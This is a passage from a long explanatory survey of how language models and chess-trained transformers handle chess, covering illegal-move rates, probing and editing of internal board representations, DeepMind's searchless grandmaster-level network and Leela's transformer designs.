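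The example prompt that Kagi published also contains a mistake. It asks for White's best move, but the FEN has Black to move, and it can't be White's turn because White's queen is already checking the black king. The mismatch probably comes from the Lichess puzzle file, which stores each position one move before the puzzle begins. In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) played that move before showing the position to a model. If Kagi's other prompts had the same mismatch, some of the illegal moves were answers to a contradictory question. However, GPT-4o's 50% suggests that the models could usually work out what Kagi wanted.

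### Rates since 2025

Wen and colleagues tested knowledge of the rules directly. Of their 3,500 questions, 1,100 cover basic facts, such as which pieces give check, which moves are legal, or what the FEN is after up to 15 more moves. A list of legal moves counts as correct only if it is complete and includes no illegal ones. GPT-5 with reasoning on answered 97% of these basic questions correctly, so it knows the rules, and ignorance of them can explain few of its illegal moves.

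GPT-5 could still misread the board. In one question, the sixth rank of the FEN was `p2bp1Np`. The `1` stands for an empty square on f6, so the white knight is on g6, but GPT-5 placed it on f6 and then described an attack along the wrong file. Wen and colleagues list such misreadings as one of four frequent failures. The others are false reasoning about legality during calculation, sound analysis followed by a wrong final move, and claims that a question had no answer.

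Adding a plain list of pieces and their squares to the prompts, so that the models did not have to decode the FEN, raised accuracy over the whole benchmark from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task asks for exactly this list, but it makes up only 100 of the 3,500 questions and can account for at most 2.9 percentage points of either gain. Reading the position was evidently a serious obstacle for both models, though neither was among the strongest tested.

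*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* reports that illegal moves became steadily more frequent as positions became less like those the models were likely to have seen. In the least familiar group of positions, at least 70% of the moves were illegal for every GPT model tested. The quality of the legal moves also fell as positions became less familiar.

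Carefully chosen moves can also provoke an illegal move early in a game. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher got both versions to make an illegal move in August 2025 with a sequence of only four moves, after similar results with o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The sequence was selected because it works, so it shows that the failure exists but not how often it occurs.

The most detailed public figures for 2026 come from a leaderboard called ChessBench. *ChessBench* (2026), a July commentary by Anthropic's Claude hosted on a York University server, reproduces some of its scores. The commentary is a secondary account, so its conclusions deserve less weight than the scores it copies. The leaderboard's coherence score is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the share of games with an illegal move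 is at most 1 minus the coherence score. The last column below is an estimate that assumes 40 moves per game and the same chance p of an illegal move each time, which makes coherence equal to (1 − p)^41.

| Model | Coherence | Games with an illegal move, at most | Estimated illegal rate per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.810 | 19.0% | 0.5% |
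| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 23.6% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 0.716 | 28.4% | 0.8% |

By the same formula, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would score about 0.84 on Acher's 2023 games, or 0.99 if only the six real violations counted. The harnesses and opponents differ, so these scores can't be used to rank the models, but they imply little progress in playing legal moves.

According to the commentary, current models play weakly because they make illegal moves, but its own figures fit this explanation poorly. GPT-5.4 leads on coherence but has a rating of 1029, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview breaks the rules more often and has the highest rating, 1149.

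### What a list of legal moves changes

A harness can prevent most illegal moves by listing the legal ones in the prompt. *ChessArena* (2025) found that this almost eliminated illegal moves and improved results overall. But models without reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, often skipped the analysis when given the list and simply named a move. Without it, they went through the possibilities piece by piece and often chose better moves. This may be why a list of legal moves made GPT-4o play worse in Dynomight's experiments.

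In other tests, some models still gave illegal moves even when they had a list of legal ones. Lesort and colleagues included the list in October 2026, and illegal-move rates still varied a lot between models. Jev 1.13 couldn't give an illegal move because it is a classifier that chooses only among the legal ones. According to *ChessBench*, the list raised the share of legal moves from 8% to 73% for an unspecified version of Claude Opus.

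Giving the model a list of legal moves removes the need to follow the position, apply the rules and spell the move correctly, all at once, so that jump can't show which of these had failed. The commentary is therefore too confident in treating it as confirmation that the model had lost track of the board. The remaining 27% is more informative because copying a move from a list requires no chess. Those failures presumably came from problems with instructions or format, which probably also lowered the original 8%. Adding only the positions of the pieces, as Wen and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the model lost track of the board, because the model still has to apply the rules.

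A list of legal moves in SAN may also reveal part of the answer, because SAN marks checkmate with "#" and UCI notation does not. A model given a SAN list, as Pythia was in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, can find a mate in one by looking for that symbol.

Making only legal moves isn't enough to play chess well. Kolasani and colleagues found that only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even when models could request a list of legal moves. Others fell short partly because they failed to follow the command format. When a competition doesn't provide the list, illegal moves alone can decide a match, as they did for Kimi K2 in the exhibition tournament of August 2025.

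### Blindfold play or no understanding

Some writers treat an illegal move as proof that nothing like understanding produces a model's legal moves. Kagi calls illegal moves "a complete failure of the model to internalize the board state" and the rules. The *ChessBench* commentary adds that people who have learned chess, at any level, almost never move a bishop through a pawn.

*A Harness for LLM Chess*, a 2026 blog post on Lichess, argues that comparing models with people is unfair because people look at a board, while a model has to reconstruct one from a transcript, which is closer to playing blindfold. Its remedy is a harness that shows the current position on every turn, keeps each model's earlier reasoning in view, and rejects illegal moves and prompts the model again.

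Measured rates of illegal moves contradict the strict version of the sceptical argument. A board has 4,032 combinations of a start square and a different end square, and a typical middlegame position allows 30 to 40 legal moves, so a blind guess would be legal less than 1% of the time. Even Mixtral 8x7B did far better than that, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct broke a rule of movement about once in 3,800 moves. Its legal play after Acher's random openings is further evidence against the argument.

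The blindfold comparison fits some of the evidence. Six of the eight violations that Acher examined involved overlooking a piece along a line, a mistake one would expect from a person who can't see the board. GPT-5's error was similar, since it could state the rules but had a knight on the wrong square. Other findings don't fit. A blindfold player should make more mistakes as the game goes on, but Acher saw no such increase in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's long games. Most blindfold players could also keep track of a position for four moves.

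Kagi's results fit the comparison least well, because those models had the whole position in the prompt and still gave illegal answers in up to 83% of cases. A person given a FEN could set up the pieces and look at them, but the model has only the string and has to count empty squares to work out where each piece stands. The FEN therefore removes the burden on memory without providing a view of the board. Clearer input, such as the piece list in *ChessQA*, helps but doesn't eliminate the problem. In the harness post, some moves and explanations were still so detached from the game that someone had to check the logs to see whether the model had received the position at all.

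## Whether the network represents the board

A language model that continues a game record with a legal move may be tracking where the pieces stand, or it may only have learned which moves usually follow one another. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained only on moves, where researchers control the training data and can inspect every number inside the network.

Word-for-word memory cannot explain how these models play legal moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models of 25 million and 50 million parameters on 16 million Lichess games in PGN. In a sample of 100 games that the models played, none matched a training game past the tenth turn, yet 99.8% of the larger model's moves were legal. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model on Othello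 games after removing every game that began with one particular first move, a quarter of all possible games. The model still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. It remains unclear whether such a model computes the position or relies on a large stock of partial patterns.

### Testing with an unfinished move

UCI notation offers a way to test this without looking inside the network. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained small transformers on games in UCI and then gave them prompts such as this one:

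`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1`

The prompt ends with f1, the starting square of White's next move, and the model has to give the destination square. The bishop on f1 can move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. An answer of g1 would suggest that the model represents the wrong piece on f1, and an answer of g2 would suggest that it doesn't represent White's pawn on g2.

The test used 1,000 prompts from deep in games that the models had not seen, after 51 to 100 half-moves.

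| Training games | Legal answers, piece that really moved next | Legal answers, any movable piece |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a version of their model on games in which 15% of the moves included a letter for the piece. They could then end a prompt with `N` to see where the model placed a knight. After training on 200,000 games, the model gave a correct square every time for the type of piece that moved next, and 99.6% of the time for other types.

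These models could evidently locate pieces very well. They did worse when they had to move a piece that no sensible player would have moved, which suggests that their grasp of the rules depended partly on which moves are common. But the test covers only the model's output, and a good enough set of patterns could produce the same answers without representing the board.

### Reading the board with a probe

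A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called an activation, to the next. A probe is a small classifier that takes this list as its input and predicts a fact about the position. In Karvonen's models the activation has 512 numbers, and each square of the board has its own probe:

`P = softmax(A · W)`

Multiplying the activation A by W, a 512-by-13 table of weights, gives 13 scores, one for an empty square and one for each of the 12 kinds of piece. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Karvonen fitted the weights on 10,000 games, without changing the language model, and tested them on another 10,000. The probe is called linear because each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation.

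The probes identified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 50-million-parameter model. Many squares are easy to guess, since at least half are always empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for most of a game. As a control, Karvonen trained the same probes on a network of the same design with random weights. They reached 74.7%, so training on games added about 25 percentage points.

Another control checks whether the probe is flexible enough to fit any set of answers. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which probes the small general-purpose model Qwen2.5-1.5B for properties of game boards, shuffled the correct answers and trained the probes again. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the retrained probes averaged 0.50 and never exceeded 0.61, whereas probes that could fit anything would have scored higher.

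The first attempt to read the board from a network with linear probes failed. Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million random Othello games. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong on at least 20% of squares, compared with about 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine their inputs in more complicated ways, cut the error to 1.7%, but the extra layer hardly helped on the random network.

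*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that the more powerful probe might have computed the board rather than found it in the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a sceptic's comparison with a climate model. Someone could extract jet streams from the model's numbers, but few people would conclude that the model understands them.

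Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed the doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of as black or white, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The simple probe had failed to predict colour because "mine" means black when Black is to move and white when White is to move, so no fixed weighted sum of the "mine or yours" label and the turn can give the colour.

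Chess models also represent pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than as white and black. In the blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen's linear probe was 86% accurate when classifying pieces as white or black, and 99.2% accurate when classifying them as "mine" or "yours". Karvonen guesses that the network learns one procedure for choosing a move and reuses it for both sides.

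Nanda and colleagues also found some of the steps the network uses to represent the Othello board. In the first layer, parts of the network copy forward information about which squares players have already used. That information is enough to tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time. Later layers encode which discs the latest move flipped.

### Editing the board

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activation so that the probe decodes a different position, keep the written moves the same, and check whether the model's next move changes to fit the new position. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls such a change strong evidence that the network computes a representation of the board and relies on it.

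Li and colleagues adjusted the activations of Othello-GPT in small steps until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. If the altered board allowed N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can produce, so the method worked just as well where no remembered sequence could have led to the position.

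With the "mine or yours" code, Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition per layer:

`x' = x + α · d`

Here x is the activation, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α is the strength of the edit. Flipping a disc this way reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Karvonen edited a chess model's activations in the same way. When the model was about to move a pawn from c2 to c3, for example, Karvonen subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, removed the pawn from a copy of the real board, and had the model choose five moves. Over 5,000 such positions, 92.0% of the edited model's moves were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 40.5% for the unedited model, which often moved the missing piece. On the real board, the edit reduced the share of legal moves from 99.9% to 85.4%, because some of the new moves, such as a queen moving to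 c2, were legal only with the piece gone.

The edit was crude and also blurred the network's record of the other pawns, so some of the remaining 8% of moves may have been illegal because of the method rather than a flaw in how the network represents the board. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength for each move separately, about 98% of the moves were legal.

### A random opening

A strange opening should separate a model that computes the position from one that recalls familiar sequences. Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, prints a randomly generated game that begins:

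`1. h4 d6 2. Rh3 Be6 3. Re3 Bxa2`

White's rook has moved from h1 to h3 and then to e3, directly in front of the king's pawn, so e4, one of the most common moves in recorded games, is illegal. A model that relied only on common sequences would have none that matched this game and might well play e4. If the model instead represented the board accurately, it would have the rook on e3 and could rule out e4. It could also find Rxa2, which wins a bishop.

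Karvonen had the models play Stockfish level 0 (roughly 1300 Elo) in 5,000 games from the usual starting position and 5,000 after 20 random moves. They played much worse after the random openings, as one would expect if they had memorized games. The first column of figures gives the 50-million-parameter model's scores.

| Start | Unedited | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
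| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

A linear probe on the model's activations classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a random network. The model was never given the players' ratings, but estimating their skill presumably helps it predict their next move. After random openings, the same probe classified 99.4% of games as low-skill.

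*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's account of these experiments for general readers, therefore suggests that the model was imitating weak players. To test this, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 between weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages to represent skill. Adding this difference to the model's activations recovered about half of the strength lost to the random opening. It helped little from the normal start, perhaps because the players in the training data had an average rating of 1690, which was above the model's level.

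Random opening moves could give one side a winning position and make the better player's skill irrelevant. To check this, Karvonen compared two levels of Stockfish and reported in a forum discussion, under the name karvonenadam, that level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves.

This supports Carlini's suggestion that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did worse on puzzles after absurd game records because bad moves predict more bad moves. Some newer evidence also supports Carlini's other explanation, that strange moves disrupt the network's record of the board.

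*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters on different sets of chess games. Each model then played Black against several opponents until it made an illegal move or the game ended. The opponent most effective at causing illegal moves chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The table shows how often a model trained on Lichess games eventually made an illegal move.

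| White's moves | Familiar opening | 20 random half-moves | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| The model's own choice, if legal | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Chosen to provoke an illegal reply | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

Imitation of weak players can't explain these failures, because even the weakest games in the training data contain only legal moves. The model evidently tracked the position and applied the rules less reliably when the position was unfamiliar. Larger models may do better, since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct rarely made illegal moves after Acher's random openings.

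### A board that the network may not use

Balogh and Jelasity also question whether the predicted move depends on the board that a probe recovers. They placed linear probes on the last layer of each model and computed the change in the activation that would most improve the predicted move and the change that would most improve the probe's prediction of the board. If the move depended on that board, the directions of the two changes should overlap, but they were almost at right angles in all 24 models.

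Other results supported the same conclusion. Training a model to predict the board along with the next move hardly reduced its illegal moves. An opponent that steered towards positions where the probe was most wrong was far less effective at causing illegal moves than one that aimed for them directly. When the first opponent did cause the Lichess model to play illegal moves, only 19% of those moves would have been legal on the board the probe recovered. In the other 81% of cases, the last layer contained the information needed to reject the move, but the model played it anyway.

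Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the probed board plays no causal role. This seems to contradict the editing experiments, but the two looked at different layers. Karvonen also tried editing one layer at a time in the smaller, eight-layer model. After an edit to the fifth layer, 85.5% of the moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5% after an edit to the last layer and 41.0% with no edit. Plausibly, the network uses its board in the middle layers to work out the moves, and the board that a probe finds in the last layer is left over. If so, probes on the last layer are poor evidence for or against a causal role.

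Another objection is that the network may represent the board without computing it by the rules of the game. On this view, the network uses a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that are usually right. For example, one neuron in Othello-GPT becomes active when a disc has just been placed on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't apply to other parts of the board, and it is wrong when B4 or C4 was already "mine", so later layers have to correct the mistake.

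Nanda and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of an Othello game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, and its representation of the board became less accurate towards the end. Most of the few squares still empty by then are legal moves, so a rough rule may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the represented board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network apparently used both the board and shortcuts.

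Some of Balogh and Jelasity's models showed a clearer shortcut. The models were trained on games of at most 150 moves, and many became extremely unreliable as soon as a game went beyond that length. The rules for legal moves don't change at that point, so a model that applied general rules to a board should not have failed there.

Such gaps are compatible with high average accuracy. Karvonen's probes read 99.6% of squares correctly, which means they misread about one square in every four positions. Up to a quarter of positions could therefore contain an error, and the errors could be concentrated in unusual positions. Both sides of the dispute can be right, since the small models compute a board that affects their moves but do so with rules that sometimes fail.

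### General-purpose models

All of these networks learned from moves alone, whereas chess is a tiny part of a general-purpose model's training text. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, which they first trained on Othello games. The models learned similar features of the board and reached up to 99% accuracy on a measure that Yuan and Søgaard call unsupervised grounding. This shows that models of this kind can learn to represent the board, but not that they already do so before training on the game.

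Modenbach probed two general-purpose models without that kind of chess training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral Small 3.1. Modenbach gave each model random games in PGN with an instruction to find the best move, then trained 737 linear probes per model. Each probe was trained to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the player to move has a knight on f3. Because a given piece is rarely on a given square, Modenbach selected positions so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, which makes the accuracy of guessing about 50%.

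| Model | Least accurate probe | Median | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 82.5% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 76.0% | 88.7% | 98.9% |

This is the most direct evidence that ordinary chat models form some record of the position, and familiar openings can't explain it because the games were random. But it is weaker than the evidence for the small models. The accuracy figures aren't compared with those for a random network, and a probe for a knight on f3 could get some of its accuracy from detecting `Nf3` in the game record. The figures also don't show how editing the network's representation of the board would affect its moves.

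One answer that Modenbach prints suggests that a model may also fail to use this record when it writes. After 18 moves of the random game above, the model listed the pieces before choosing a move. It put a white knight on both d6 and b7, although there was only one knight, which had moved from d6 to b7. It made the same mistake with a bishop that had moved from b2 to e5, and it put White's king on d1, although the king had never left e1. Most of these errors repeat squares from the game's move list, as if the model had copied old moves without removing the pieces that had since moved on.

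## Transformers that play at grandmaster strength without search

The strongest chess-playing transformers have the same basic design as language models but are trained only on chess. They can't follow instructions or explain their moves. Most of them are given the current position as input, so they don't have to work it out from a list of moves.

In the best-known example, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 270-million-parameter network that reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people. Their 2024 paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first appeared that February as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*.

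### How DeepMind built its network

The training data came from 10 million games that people played on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues extracted every position and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million. Stockfish 16 then scored every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The dataset is called ChessBench and is unrelated to the leaderboard of the same name.

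The network learns from one scored move at a time:

1. The position enters as a FEN with its digits written out, so that `2p5` becomes `..p.....`. Every position then takes up exactly 77 characters, and a given square always has the same place in the input.
2. The move enters as one token from a list of 1,968 possible moves.
3. The label is Stockfish's score for the move, converted from centipawns to a winning chance with the Lichess formula. A forced mate counts as 100%.
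4. The range from 0% to 100% is cut into 128 equal bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin.

With the digits written out, the network doesn't have to count empty squares, which is where GPT-5 went wrong with `p2bp1Np`.

Predicting a bin is a classification task, much like predicting the next token of a text. Training minimises the usual loss for such tasks:

`loss = −Σ q(bin) · log P(bin | position, move)`

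Here P is the network's prediction and q is the target. Ruoss and colleagues spread the target slightly over the bins next to the correct one, so that a prediction close to the correct bin gives a smaller loss than one far from it. In a test with small networks, this raised puzzle accuracy from 80.6% to 82.0%. A network that predicted the winning chance as a single number solved 80.8% of the puzzles.

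To play, a program lists the legal moves and runs the network once for each. The value of a move is the average winning chance over the bins, weighted by their probabilities:

`value(move) = Σ P(bin | position, move) · winning chance of the bin`

Suppose the network splits its probability for a risky sacrifice equally between a bin near 40% and one near 80%, and puts all of its probability for a quiet move near 55%. The sacrifice averages 60%, higher than the quiet move's 55%, so the program plays it. The network never examines the opponent's replies, so anything it has learned about them has to be reflected in its prediction for each move.

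### Three things to predict

Ruoss and colleagues compared this method, which they call action-value prediction, with two alternatives. A state-value network predicts the winning chance of a position rather than of a move. To play, the program makes each legal move on a copy of the board and chooses the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest winning chance. A behavioural-cloning network predicts only which move Stockfish ranked highest, so it runs only once per turn.

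The table compares networks of 9 million parameters. The ratings come from tournaments among the three and set the weakest to 0.

| Target | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

When all three networks learn from the same games, the one that scores individual moves performs best, mostly because a typical position has about 30 legal moves and so gives it about 30 times as many examples. When each network learns from 40 million examples, the move-scoring network no longer outperforms the one that scores positions.

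Imitating the best move remains clearly worse. Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because the label leaves out most of what Stockfish computed. A move that is barely better than the alternatives gets the same label as the only move that avoids losing.

The imitation network did learn the rules, though. When it could choose from all 1,968 moves, it picked a legal one in 99.5% of ordinary test positions. The action-value network did so in only 0.5%, because its training data contained no scores for illegal moves, which left its output for them arbitrary. In play, a program that knows the rules restricts both networks to legal moves.

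### Strength and scale

The next table gives the main results. In the tournament, the networks played one another and several engines, with the largest network's rating fixed at 2299. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player found every move of the solution.

| Player | Tournament | Lichess blitz, mostly against bots | Lichess blitz, against people | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | – | 88.9% |
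| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 2156 | – | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | – | 1755 | – | 66.5% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | – | 99.8% |

The rating of 2895 is well above the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess, but it comes from 174 blitz games against people. The same network's rating was almost 600 points lower against bots. Ruoss and colleagues claim grandmaster strength only against humans and suggest three reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on until the game ends. The two groups rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Bots may also punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

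Some evidence supports the last explanation. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that a single tactical blunder in each game could explain most of the losses to bots. They also described an aggressive style, with frequent sacrifices that were hard for the opponent to answer even when they weren't sound. This style works better against a person with little time than against an engine that calculates the refutation.

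The column for bots gives the fairest comparison with a general-purpose model. By that measure, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, with a rating of 1755, was 544 points below the largest chess network and 299 below the smallest, which has only 9 million parameters. The 1755 rating is consistent with Acher's estimate.

More parameters helped only with enough data. When trained on positions from 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, fitting their training examples at the expense of new ones. This didn't happen with 100,000 games. With the total number of parameters held constant, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. More layers let a network carry out more steps of computation in sequence, but the benefit evidently ran out at around 16.

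Removing duplicate positions greatly improved puzzle accuracy. When Ruoss and colleagues instead sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, so that common openings dominated, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so to get these results the network must have learned something that carries over to new positions.

### How much search is left

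The network chooses moves without search, but Stockfish produced every training label by searching for 50 milliseconds. Ruoss and colleagues describe the result as an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm, compressed into a network that can produce an answer in one pass. On average, their largest network took 57 milliseconds per position and the Stockfish setup took about 1.5 seconds, though on different hardware from what a typical user would have.

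Scoring each legal move is also close to a search one half-move deep, and *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) classifies the action-value and state-value networks this way. However, a search normally constructs the position after each move, whereas the action-value network receives only the current position and the name of the move. This objection is less important because the best Leela networks reach a similar strength with a single run per turn.

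The network also needed outside help in two situations. Because its only input was a FEN, it couldn't tell when a move would allow a draw by repetition. The program therefore checked for such moves and set their value to 50%. The network still couldn't plan several moves ahead to avoid a forced repetition.

The other problem arose in completely won positions. Moves that lead to mate in three and mate in five both belong in the top bin, so the network's scores don't favor the faster one. It could switch from one winning plan to another on each move and never finish. When the top five moves all scored above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them, so it did rely on search, but only in positions that were already winning.

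Full search still adds a lot of strength. AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations from the current position, explores promising moves more often, and usually plays the move it has visited most. In the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, adding 400 simulations to the position evaluations raised AlphaZero's rating from 1992 to 2470 and Leela's from 2418 to 2858. AlphaZero with search was rated 171 points higher than the 270-million-parameter network, although the two solved almost the same share of puzzles.

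### Leela's transformers

Later in February 2024, the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) responded with their own comparison. Lc0 (2024) tested its networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated from 2200 to 2800, again without search, and took DeepMind's figures from the paper. Its latest networks solved considerably more puzzles than DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network when they evaluated the position after every legal move. The newest, BT4, solved more even when it just played its first choice.

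A Leela network has two outputs. The policy gives each move a probability, and the value estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. Both learn from games that Leela plays against itself with search. The policy learns to predict how often the search visited each move, and the value learns to predict the result. Leela's networks therefore also depend on search for their training, but the search is guided by an earlier Leela network instead of Stockfish.

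In Leela's older convolutional networks, each layer combined information from neighbouring squares, so information about a piece on h8 needed at least seven layers to reach a1 (Lc0, *Transformer Progress*, 2024). In a transformer, attention lets any square use information from any other within one layer. BT1, the project's first transformer, was about as strong as its best convolutional network in August 2022. By February 2024, BT4's policy was 270 points stronger, with fewer parameters and less computation.

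Much of that gain came from fitting attention to the geometry of chess. In ordinary text, nearby words are often the most relevant, but a bishop on a1 may matter more to h8 than to a2. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the current design, which gives each of the 64 squares its own token and computes attention as follows:

`attention(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d + b_ij)`

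The term `q_i · k_j` measures how relevant the contents of square j are to square i, and d is a scaling constant. The network computes the extra term `b_ij` from a compressed summary of the whole position, so the connection between two squares can change during the game. In one example, `q_i · k_j` picks out important pieces and `b_ij` picks out squares a rook's move from c1, which together link the white rook on c1 to a pinned black knight on c5. In networks of about 4 million parameters, this design was 83 points stronger than one that only gave each square a fixed location label.

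Monroe and colleagues used the tournament method of Ruoss and colleagues and set the rating of DeepMind's largest network to its published value of 2299. The network scored 94.2% on their puzzle test, slightly below the original figure.

| Network | How it chooses a move | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | scores every legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
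| Leela convolutional, 195 million | policy's first choice | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela convolutional, 195 million | best position after a move | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| Leela transformer, 191 million | policy's first choice | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela transformer, 191 million | best position after a move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

The transformer's policy is probably a little stronger than DeepMind's network, though each rating has a margin of error of about 36 points. It also uses about one fifty-sixth of the computation, but DeepMind wasn't trying to build an efficient engine, and Leela's design includes much more knowledge of the board. The policy of an earlier version, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), had already reached a rating of 2347 with about one-thirtieth of the computation of DeepMind's network.

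Such a network can evaluate some positions more accurately than a search of billions of positions. In a fortress, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break. Monroe and Chalmers describe one from a game between Leela and Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still gave White an advantage of about seven pawns. Their network put the chance of a draw at 76% and gave a probability of 93% to the only move that held the draw. They chose this example to illustrate a strength, so it doesn't show how often the network is right when Stockfish is wrong.

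The new networks also made the complete engine stronger. With the same search, Leela gained more than 100 points over its convolutional version and defeated Stockfish in the final of the TCEC Cup 11, a 32-engine knockout tournament. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months of development between versions 16 and 17. A Leela network is also the chess half of Queen, the model by Bhaskar and colleagues that explains its moves in words.

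Monroe and colleagues used the same architecture to predict what people would play. Their 79-million-parameter model, Maia-3, predicted 57.1% of moves in Lichess blitz games. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, had come fairly close, with 53.7% on the same games. This task is more like continuing a game record than finding the best move.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that learning from a searching engine is not the best preparation for playing without one. The training games contain positions that arise when both sides search, but a network playing without search makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. The paper has a Leela network play itself without search and rewards it for the results. It also notes that the ratings of such networks depend on the pool of opponents, as the earlier gap between ratings of 2895 and 2299 showed.

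### Looking ahead within one pass

A network that plays this well without search might recognise patterns that usually favour a certain move, or it might work out future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for representations of future moves inside Leela's T82, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The study used only T82's policy output and selected 22,500 puzzles that T82 solved but a smaller Leela network did not.

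In one of these, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it has found the checkmate, information about h4 should affect that choice.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece added or removed. They copied the activation for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much the probability of the correct first move fell. They selected alterations that changed T82's choice but barely affected the smaller network, since these were more likely to affect calculation than simple pattern recognition.

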